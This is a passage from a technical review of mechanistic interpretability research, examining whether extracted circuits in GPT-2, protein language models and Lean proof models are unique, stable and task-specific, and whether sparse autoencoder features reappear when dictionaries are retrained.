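A procedure that chooses among several faithful circuits by a fixed rule will choose the same one on every run. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden nodes, and its output equals its input x:

output = a − b + c, where a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x) and c = x

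ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and an analyst tests whether the network needs each node by setting one at a time to zero. Removing a gives 0, removing b gives 2x, and removing c gives 0. Each removal changes the output, so the search keeps all three nodes, whatever order it tries them in. Yet either a or c alone reproduces the output exactly. These two circuits share no nodes, and the search will never return either of them. They differ only on negative inputs, where a gives 0 and c still gives x.

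ACDC shows the same thing in GPT-2 small. It tests the heads within a layer in the order of their arbitrary numbering. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order for IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. An analyst who kept the default order would not see this variation.

Voting can hide alternatives too. Suppose a method picks the induction head in the invented example 60% of the time and the duplicate-token head the other 40%. A majority vote over five runs selects the induction head 68% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 runs selects it almost always. The extra runs turn a 60/40 split into a stable answer, even though the duplicate-token head works as well as it did before. A certification threshold of 0.95 would drop both heads and leave the circuit without the signal it needs.

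Even edges that appear in every run's circuit may be avoidable. Chen and colleagues reduced their 11 shared IOI edges to three and then barred the search from using those three. The search could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard workflow returns one circuit per dataset because it assumes one mechanism per task. An analyst has to search for other circuits to find out whether that one is unique.

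When the set of candidate neurons is small enough, every subset can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A fixed rule selected 12 neurons for each question. Patching them with activations from a question about the country alone often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where patching the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Changing an answer is an easier test than reproducing the model's behaviour, so these subsets are not complete circuits. But they show that a repeatable selection can contain several subsets that explain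 the same effect equally well.

A stable selection can also be uninformative. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by zero ablation. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions and on ten new ones. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The answers depended on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

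## Are heads and components more stable than edges, and do they say as much?

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 is a single entry in a list of heads, but 430 edges of the computation graph begin or end there. Of these, 354 lead into its query, key and value inputs, and 76 carry its output to later components. If two analysts each keep a different one of those edges, both still list the head. A list of heads should therefore change less between extractions than a list of edges, and it usually does. This agreement may still mean little, because the list may include so many of the candidates that chance would produce the same overlap, or because an extraction on any other task might return much the same list.

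### Heads and neurons in protein models

The best case for heads comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the protein language models ESM-3 and ESM-C. These models read a protein as a string of amino acids and fill in masked ones. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, often with a few amino acids changed. If an amino acid is masked in one copy, the model can look it up in the other.

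Pomerants and colleagues scored every head and MLP block with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set of top scorers that reached 85% faithfulness. They then ranked single neurons within the selected blocks. They did this five times, each on a new sample of 500 proteins, and counted the parts that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. The table shows the results for ESM-3. The last column gives the count expected if each run had picked the same number of parts at random.

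| Part (number in the model) | Typical circuit | In any run | In four or more runs | Chance, four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (1,152) | 158 | 180 | 149 | 2 |
| MLP blocks (48) | 46 | 47 | 45 | 47 |
| Neurons (about 200,000) | about 5,400 | 9,461 | 3,394 | fewer than 1 |

Heads are clearly more stable than neurons. Of the heads that appeared in any run, 83% appeared in at least four, compared with 36% of the neurons. In ESM-C, the shares are 82% and 18%. The MLP row isn't evidence of stability, because a circuit that contains 46 of 48 blocks will repeat on any data.

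The percentage in the neuron row understates how stable neurons are, because each extra run adds stray neurons to the "any run" column. The recurring neurons make up about 63% of a typical circuit's neurons in ESM-3 and 44% in ESM-C, whereas almost none would recur by chance. They are also more selective than the recurring heads, making up 1.7% of all neurons in ESM-3, compared with 13% of all heads.

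The five runs differed only in their proteins. Pomerants and colleagues also tested a different corruption method. In their main experiments, they make the corrupted copy by replacing each amino acid with a similar one. When they shuffled the amino acids instead, the new circuits contained 83% of the original neurons. However, shuffling also tends to produce larger circuits, which would contain more of the original neurons by chance alone.

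Pomerants and colleagues sorted the 149 recurring heads by what the heads attend to. Ninety-nine attend to positions a fixed distance away along the protein, 43 favour particular amino acids, and only seven are induction heads, which match a position in one copy of a repeat to the same position in the other. Those seven are clearly tied to repeats, but a head that attends three places to the left could be useful for almost any prediction about a protein. The study compared circuits for three kinds of repeat but not for an unrelated task, so the 149 may include many heads that would appear in the circuit for any protein task.

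### Nodes and edges of the same two circuits

Chen and colleagues' search for two different IOI circuits penalised shared edges but not shared nodes, so it could connect the same components through different edges. The resulting circuits share 4.1% of their edges and 64% of their nodes. Random selections of the same sizes would share 1.9% of their edges and about 54% of their nodes. Chance therefore accounts for about 52 of the 60 percentage points between the circuits' node and edge overlap.

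Whether nodes agree better than edges after correcting for chance depends on the correction. Edge overlap is about twice its chance level, while node overlap is only 1.2 times its chance level. But nodes score higher, at 0.22 against 0.02, on a kappa-style measure of how far overlap has moved from chance towards perfect agreement. The nodes' chance level of 54% also means that each circuit uses about 70% of them, so listing a circuit's nodes does little to narrow down where the mechanism is.

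Random edges set a higher baseline than random nodes, since two random sets of 1,000 edges involve exactly the same components. By comparison, the circuits' 64% overlap is low. Each circuit concentrates its edges on part of the model, and the two parts only partly overlap.

### Ten heads out of 1,024

Sheng and Fu wanted a task whose rules they knew in advance, so they trained models to predict the next step of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one problem, the model has proofs of p, q, and an irrelevant d, and must prove "(p and q) or r". It has no proof of r, so it should choose the left side and combine p with q. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule ("atomic" tasks), and five combine rules ("compositional" tasks). Names and irrelevant premises vary at random while the rules stay fixed.

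The models are transformers with eight layers of 128 heads, trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning. Some are dense, and others have between 25% and 90% of their weights held at zero. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from them:

- The core circuit contains individual MLP neurons and channels of attention output. Mask learning chooses them so that the model still predicts the right step when everything else is ablated.
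- The extended support graph comes from the same procedure but adds nodes for what each component reads and writes and for queries and keys.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks the nodes and keeps the smallest tested set whose loss after ablation stays within a budget.

Heads in a dense model and a 75% sparse one were ranked by how many selected connections pass through them. The two models' top-ten lists overlapped by 0.67 on problems that both solved and by 0.55 on near misses. Groups of connections in the same graphs overlapped by only 0.16 and 0.14, respectively.

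This looked like good evidence for coarser descriptions. The random baseline for heads was 0.20, and fewer than one in a thousand random draws reached the observed value. In the abstract they posted in July 2026, Sheng and Fu describe the set of selected heads as one of two summaries that "stay stable".

The current version withdraws that claim because of how the software handled ties. Connection counts are small whole numbers, so many heads tie. If three heads stand out and 60 others tie for the remaining seven places in a list of ten, the software fills those places in order of head number. It does this in both models, so the same low-numbered heads enter both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the graphs and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.03 on both sets of problems. In a list of ten, the number of shared heads fell from about eight to about half of one.

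The random baseline didn't reveal this because it drew heads at random from the 31 that had made any list, which doesn't favour low numbers. A baseline has to repeat the whole selection procedure, including tie-breaking, on scores that carry no information. Under the same rule, 90% sparse models trained from different seeds overlapped by 0.95, which might have raised suspicion earlier because head numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks.

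Sheng and Fu also ablated each of the 1,024 heads and ranked them by the measured effect on the loss. The dense and sparse models' top tens overlapped by 0.006 on average, or one shared head across all nine tasks, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. This confirms that the earlier figure of 0.67 reflected the software. It doesn't show that the models work differently, again because the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

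The connection counts contain some signal. Heads among the 100 with the largest ablation effects filled 31 of the 90 places in the nine top-ten lists in the dense model and 46 in the sparse one, compared with about nine expected by chance. This baseline ignores the clustering of the selected heads in certain layers, so some of the excess may come from picking the right layers rather than the right heads.

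None of this makes head lists unstable in general. EAP-IG and similar methods produce continuous scores that seldom tie, so the protein result is safe from this error. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on one model, they compared groups of connections, not heads. In the dense model, the top-ten lists overlapped by 0.17 to 0.18 more than random selections did, and in the sparse model by only 0.03 to 0.04 more. The order of the groups was more informative than which ones made the top ten. A measure of rank agreement was 0.86 to 0.88 in both models, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

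### Circuit size as a summary

The other summary in the July abstract, a ranking of models by circuit size, survived. Circuit size is the share of all candidate nodes that the extraction selects. Sheng and Fu ranked three groups of models that had the same reinforcement learning but different earlier training. In that earlier training, "atomic-only" models had seen only the single-rule problems, "composition-only" models only the combined ones, and "curriculum" models both.

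They ran the extraction twice for the core circuit. For the other two graphs, they compared a version that merges each head's query and key nodes with one that keeps them separate. The selected share changed by at most 0.024 on average, and the ranking of the three groups stayed the same in all six combinations of graph and training data. Three groups can be ranked in six ways, so a single match would happen by chance one time in six.

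The ranking did change with the kind of graph and with the loss budget:

| Graph | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Atomic-only | Composition-only | Curriculum |
| Pruning graph, budget 0.04 | Curriculum | Atomic-only | Composition-only |
| Pruning graph, budgets 0.08 to 0.20 | Atomic-only | Curriculum | Composition-only |

Either curriculum or composition-only training can therefore appear to produce the most compact mechanism. The curriculum models move from second place to first when the loss budget tightens. However, 70% of extractions found no circuit within the budget at 0.04, and 29% found none at 0.12, the main setting. In those cases the procedure kept the tested circuit with the lowest loss, so the rankings only partly compare size at equal loss.

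Circuit size also means little when the model can't do the task. The atomic-only models solve at most 6% of the compositional problems, yet their core circuits for those problems include 77% of the nodes. The search looks for a small circuit that preserves correct answers, but these models give almost none. The circuits may be large because the search failed to prune them, not because the mechanism is spread across the network.

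Within one fixed procedure, a size ranking can support a claim that one group of models needs more nodes than another, but it can't identify which nodes. Two circuits that each use 30% of a model can have no node in common, and Sheng and Fu warn that a reproducible ranking doesn't establish that the same components were found. The procedure has to stay fixed because the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for most of the variation in circuit size in Mahale's grid.

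### Would another task give the same list?

A stable list of components describes a task only if it differs from the lists for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the lists differ across six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. It uses two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

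For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study scores all units with EAP-IG and takes the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that lies inside the task circuit. For specificity, the study sets a circuit to zero and measures the loss of accuracy:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

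A gap of zero means that another task's circuit does as much damage as the task's own. The study ran each analysis at two levels, one using heads and whole MLP blocks as units and the other using single MLP neurons. It also repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal that keeps total attribution constant from layer to layer.

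| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, median (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, median (RelP) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap (RelP) | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Component circuits are consistent but almost entirely unspecific to the task, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same result. In the Gemma-2 models, the component circuit for naming Mary in the running example can contain exactly the same components as the circuit for evaluating "true and (false or true)".

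The list of components depends more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. High consistency across prompts is therefore no evidence that a second analyst using another method would name the same components.

A model can have a consistent circuit for a task it can't do. The study tracked OLMo-2-1B across its public training checkpoints. At a stricter threshold (components present in 95% of prompt circuits), consistency was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, and then fell. For most of that period, the model was near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions, so some components scored highly across prompts before the model could do these tasks.

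### Why the component lists look alike

Much of the similarity in Gemma comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a block usually gets a higher score than a head, perhaps because it contains thousands of neurons. The top 10% is 24 components, and for most prompts nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The task circuits contain 19 to 24 of the 26 blocks. Based on the published counts, the average overlap between tasks is about 0.8, compared with 0.73 for two random selections of 22 blocks. There are only 14,950 ways to choose 22 blocks from 26, vastly fewer than the number of possible edge lists of ordinary length in GPT-2 small.

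The specificity test can hardly succeed with so many blocks in the circuit. Setting 20 MLP blocks to zero probably leaves a model that can't do anything, and if accuracy falls to its minimum whichever circuit is removed, the gap must be zero. RelP circuits in the Gemma-2 models contain more heads and fewer MLP blocks, and their gap rises to 13 or 14 points. To show that a circuit matters, the study also compares ablating it with ablating equally many random components of the same types from outside the circuit. But when a Gemma circuit already holds 22 of 26 MLP blocks, only four are left to draw from.

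This objection doesn't explain everything, because different tasks do rely on the same components at this level. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits are mostly heads in five of the six tasks, but all six share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). Random selections with the same numbers of blocks and heads would share about three blocks and no heads. The RelP gap is also within about a point of zero in both Llama models and in Qwen.

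*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* considers three possible reasons why different tasks share components. One is that MLP blocks store facts, turn tokens into usable representations and adjust positional information, which every task needs. Another is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two tasks can then use different features inside the same head or block, and a list of components won't show the difference. The third is that models reuse general operations because reuse helps them generalise. Shared components would then be a real property of the mechanism, and it would be wrong to expect separate circuits.

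The three shared Llama heads fit the first and third reasons. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that have no relevant information to retrieve. Head 15.18 attends to the tokens that matter for each task, with 47% of its attention going to the names in IOI, 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic. An analyst who studied only IOI might label it a name head. The study doesn't examine the 14 shared MLP blocks, where superposition would be the more likely explanation.

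These results also bear on earlier research cited in the study. Researchers found that the IOI circuit of GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and concluded that the two tasks use the same algorithm. They may be right, but the 78% supports that conclusion only if the circuit for an unrelated task shares far fewer heads.

### Specific neurons, changing features

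The 4% consistency of neuron circuits and the roughly 60% recurrence of a typical neuron circuit in the protein models measure different things. Pomerants and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 proteins and then ranked the neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ranks them separately on every prompt, and single-prompt scores are very noisy. A task circuit built from 1,000 votes might still repeat well on another 1,000 prompts, since a vote share near the 50% threshold has a standard error of only 1.6 points, but the study doesn't report that comparison. It does show that the neuron list for a task describes hardly any individual prompt.

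Comparisons of neuron specificity need to correct for circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for the colour questions has about 6,900 neurons, and the one for the hard science questions has about 170. Removing more neurons should do more damage, so part of the gap for the colour task may reflect circuit size rather than the task. The small science circuits are more convincing evidence of specificity. Ablating them reduces accuracy on the science tasks by more than half, well above the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits, most of which are far larger.

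Features might combine the strengths of both levels. The study tested this in Gemma 2 2B with one public sparse autoencoder per layer, each with about 16,000 features. All figures in this table are for that model under EAP-IG.

| Unit | Average consistency | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
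| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features behave much like neurons. Their gain in consistency comes largely from addition, where consistency rises from 4% to 41%. Dictionaries four times as large gave about the same consistency on the three tasks tested. Feature circuits are also about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242, but much of that difference comes from the set-up. The feature analysis takes the top 10% of the features whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, which is one to three thousand per prompt, while 10% of all neurons is about 24,000.

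The autoencoders also leave between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The study held that remainder at its normal value during ablation, so any part of a mechanism that the autoencoders missed kept working.

On IOI, removing the 256 features that most prompts have in common left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top 10% made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. The study concludes that the common features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is uneven because the second ablation removes many more features, but the conclusion is plausible. If "Mary" and "Alice" do have different features, any fixed list for the task has to leave out the features that select the name.

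### The task-specific parts that remain

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that subtracting one task's circuit from another's usually doesn't isolate what is specific to each task. It compared every pair of tasks, using only components that appear in the circuit for every one of a task's prompts, and ablated the shared and unshared components separately. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the unshared ones hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. The exception was addition, where ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

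Sheng and Fu subtracted the circuits of related tasks instead of unrelated ones. For each compositional task, they defined bridge nodes as the core-circuit nodes outside the circuits of the corresponding single-rule tasks. When they ablated the bridge nodes in the 75% sparse model by replacing their activations with averages, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 29.5% on "(p or q) or r" and from 99.5% to 40.5% on "(p and q) and r". It fell by only five to seven points on two other tasks and stayed at 99.5% or more on the single-rule tasks. Sheng and Fu also compared smaller samples of bridge and non-bridge nodes, equal in number and matched by layer, type and score. Ablating the bridge samples left accuracy at 79% or more on the compositional tasks and barely changed it on the single-rule tasks. Ablating the non-bridge samples reduced accuracy to below 9% on the compositional tasks and also reduced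 it severely on the single-rule tasks.

They also kept a circuit and ablated the rest of the model, because ablating the circuit itself can damage the model enough to hide differences between circuits. Keeping only the circuits of the related single-rule tasks preserved 92% to 93% of the predictions on compositional problems. Keeping circuits of less closely related single-rule tasks from the same model preserved 72% to 77%, and keeping random nodes preserved about 30%. Most of what these circuits contribute is therefore common to the whole family of proofs, and perhaps to its format, while 15 to 20 points depend on having the right rules.

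The bridge nodes were much less informative in the dense model. For "(p and q) or r", the set contained 53,950 nodes, about two thirds of the candidates, and ablating it left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. The model therefore didn't need these nodes for the harder task, even though they were absent from the circuits for the simpler ones.

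## Do learned features reappear when the dictionary is retrained?

An analyst who retrains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce a circuit made of features only if the new dictionary contains the same ones.

### How training produces a dictionary

An SAE takes an activation vector h, for example the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token, and rewrites it in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

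ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a long list z of feature activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero and allows none to be negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, which is one column of W_dec, and adds up the results. If 64 of 16,384 features are active, ĥ is a weighted sum of 64 directions plus a constant. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder over hundreds of millions of tokens or more to reduce

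loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many features. In the original design, which uses ReLU for σ, S is the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its value is below that threshold.

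The seed sets the initial weights. The loss has many local minima, and gradient descent settles in one near its starting point, so two runs with different seeds may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose give this explanation for the disagreement they found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, though they had expected the minima to share more features.

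They gave every run the same activations in the same order and varied only the initial weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes the runs easier to match, so two analysts who each shuffle their own data might agree less than the figures below suggest.

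### How many features two runs share

In the best-known result, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that two runs shared only 30% of their features. They used a strict test, in which a feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other run. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, the share was 42%.

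Training more dictionaries slowly reduces the share of features found in only one of them. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The decline fits a curve that levels off above zero, so further runs would probably keep adding features that no other run has.

Some of these orphans are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a cosine of 0.10 and a quite different explanation. An analyst with only that other dictionary would probably not have found a feature for these citations.

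The share also depends on the SAE's design and training. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries and larger values of k lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Lim and colleagues found a large effect of k in Pythia-70M. In dictionaries of 8,192 features, 64% of features had a match in both of two other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

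As a control, they rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no feature passed the 0.7 threshold. Matched features in the unrotated dictionaries usually fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest candidates had a correlation of 0.03 or less. A cosine above 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two runs have found the same detector. It doesn't show that the language model uses the two directions in the same way, and testing that would require an intervention.

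### Larger dictionaries have different units

Features also change with dictionary size, so agreement between seeds would not settle what the units are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They then moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching.

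Adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually reduced the error if the feature's cosine with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Adding a feature with a close counterpart usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Swapping the counterparts avoided this. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest features in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3.

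Where features do correspond, a broad one may split into several specific ones as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues found that several features can also combine into one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only "blue square". The larger dictionary contains no extra information, but it uses fewer features per input, so its training loss is lower.

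Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine several others by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The decompositions were rough, explaining only 55% of the variance. Still, a language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. Whether GPT-2 small has one Einstein feature or a combination of several depends partly on how large a dictionary the analyst trains. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

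### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always appears from one that appears half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on a billion tokens. They took one run as the reference and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

p = number of other runs with a decoder vector at cosine 0.7 or more / 95

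On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. To produce that overall average, the remaining 38% must reappear in about 60% of the other runs on average. A second table for the same layer and dictionary size lists 45% stable and 8% unstable, so these shares are accurate only to within several percentage points.

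The mean of 0.75 is the expected share of features that one further run would match. The 30% for Llama is the same kind of number, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 small |
| Activations | One MLP block | Residual stream |
| Features | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Needed for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Any decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 |

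The stricter rule can only lower the Llama figure, and the larger dictionary probably lowers it too. Without applying one rule to both sets of SAEs, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models. The 52% is a different quantity again, since it includes only features that reappear in at least 91 of 95 runs.

For dictionaries of this size on GPT-2, the unstable share also varied by layer, falling from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. More training reduced the unstable share in layer 7, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

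Unstable features tend to respond to the surface form of words. A typical explanation for one mentions the substring "Tor" at the start of a word, while the stable features include one for the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy. But a good explanation doesn't guarantee stability, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with high explanation scores.

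Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. At those rates, removing the unstable group eliminates about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the stable group still damaged the reconstruction far more, and it also did far more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

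This test favored the unstable features, so their small average effect is convincing. But the effects were averaged over ordinary text, where a feature that fires on one token in 550 can have almost no average effect and still determine the model's answer in the sentences where it fires. An analyst who studies how a model spells or completes rare words may need the features that do worst on this test.

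### The same plane with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are often different descriptions of one reproducible subspace. For example, suppose some activations are spread evenly in all directions within a plane. One SAE could learn three features in that plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and represent any point as a sum of at most two of them with positive activations. Another run could learn features at 60°, 180° and 300° and do equally well with equally few active features.

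Each feature is now 60° from its nearest counterpart, which is a cosine of 0.5, so none of the three passes the 0.7 test. But the plane has reappeared exactly. Projecting the second run's features onto the first run's plane keeps 100% of their squared length, while projecting them onto a random plane in 768 dimensions would keep 0.3% on average.

The ambiguity disappears if the activations cluster along particular directions. For a point at 0°, the first run needs one active feature, and the second needs two, at 60° and 300°. If most points lay at 0°, 120° and 240°, pressure towards sparsity would favour the first set of axes in every run.

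Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace those features spanned was still clearly more similar between runs than random subspaces would be. So the mechanism can produce unstable features, but it may not be the only cause, even in this synthetic case. If a run learned four well-spread features in the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45° of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The learned features must therefore have clustered together or pointed partly out of the plane.

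In GPT-2 the unstable features occupy a far larger subspace, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions. Equally large sets of stable features have an effective rank of 80% to 81%, about the same as 768 directions drawn at random would have. The unstable features are therefore somewhat confined, but they still occupy most of the space.

To test whether this region reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading directions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of the variance in another run's unstable features they captured. They captured nearly as much as the other run's own r leading directions. But a random subspace would also do fairly well. If the unstable features filled 59% of the 768 dimensions evenly, their own r leading directions would capture r / (0.59 × 768) of the variance, and r random directions would capture r / 768. The random directions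 would therefore capture 59% as much variance as the best possible directions, for every r up to the effective rank.

The paper does not control for this in GPT-2. It compares the cross-run curve with the within-run curve and reports a random-subspace baseline only for the synthetic model. The closeness of the two GPT-2 curves doesn't establish that the cross-run curve is far above chance, though it may well be.

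Other evidence shows that unstable features tend to lie in a similar region in each run rather than being scattered at random. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. (F1 combines the share of flagged features that are truly unstable with the share of unstable features that are flagged. Flagging everything would score about 0.2.) However, a linear classifier only checks which side of a boundary a vector falls on, so one shared direction would be enough to explain its success. The result therefore gives little information about the other several hundred dimensions.

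*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does include a chance level, for a different group of features, which it calls a geometric cluster. The paper compares the subspace the group spans in one run with the subspaces in four other runs. The last column below rescales each score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Dimensions spanned | Agreement | Chance | Rescaled |
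|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |

Pythia-70M has the highest raw agreement and Pythia-6.9B the lowest, but the two are almost equal after rescaling. In GPT-2, the group and the unstable features span about the same share of the space, and the group's agreement of 0.683 is only nine points above chance. If the unstable features behaved similarly, the term "reproducible subspace" would be accurate but would describe a modest effect.

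A stricter control than random subspaces would be to replace one run's unstable features with an equal number of its stable features, then measure how much of the variance in the other run's unstable features they capture. If they capture as much as the unstable features do, the shared subspace is a property of the layer, not of the unstable features.

Lim and colleagues found that a feature was more likely to reappear if it had high average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. They had expected crowded features to be less stable than isolated ones, because a crowded region would leave room to choose different axes. Average similarity also predicted stability better than how often the feature fired. Crowding is not the same as low dimension, but the result makes it harder to assume that closely packed features are interchangeable.

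The other result comes from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports five features that were unstable across three seeds but had clear biological meanings. Four fire where proteins bind zinc. The fifth fires on a particular histidine in a motif found in enzymes called kinases. It detected 9 of the 23 examples in the data.

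For each feature, Jedryszek and Crook collected up to eight features per run that fired on similar positions and compared the subspaces these groups spanned. Agreement averaged 0.13, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.02. Groups for ordinary amino-acid features scored 0.36 by the same procedure. The five meaningful features scored no higher than features that had failed a test of interpretability, so there was no sign that a special shared subspace explained their instability. Five features are a small sample, and grouping them differently might give another answer. Still, the case shows that discarding unstable features can discard real discoveries.

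### Can training make dictionaries consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers have accepted instability too readily. If features change between runs, analysts have to relabel them each time, and no one can use a new dictionary to check a circuit built from them. They say developers should report consistency alongside reconstruction error and consider both when choosing training settings.

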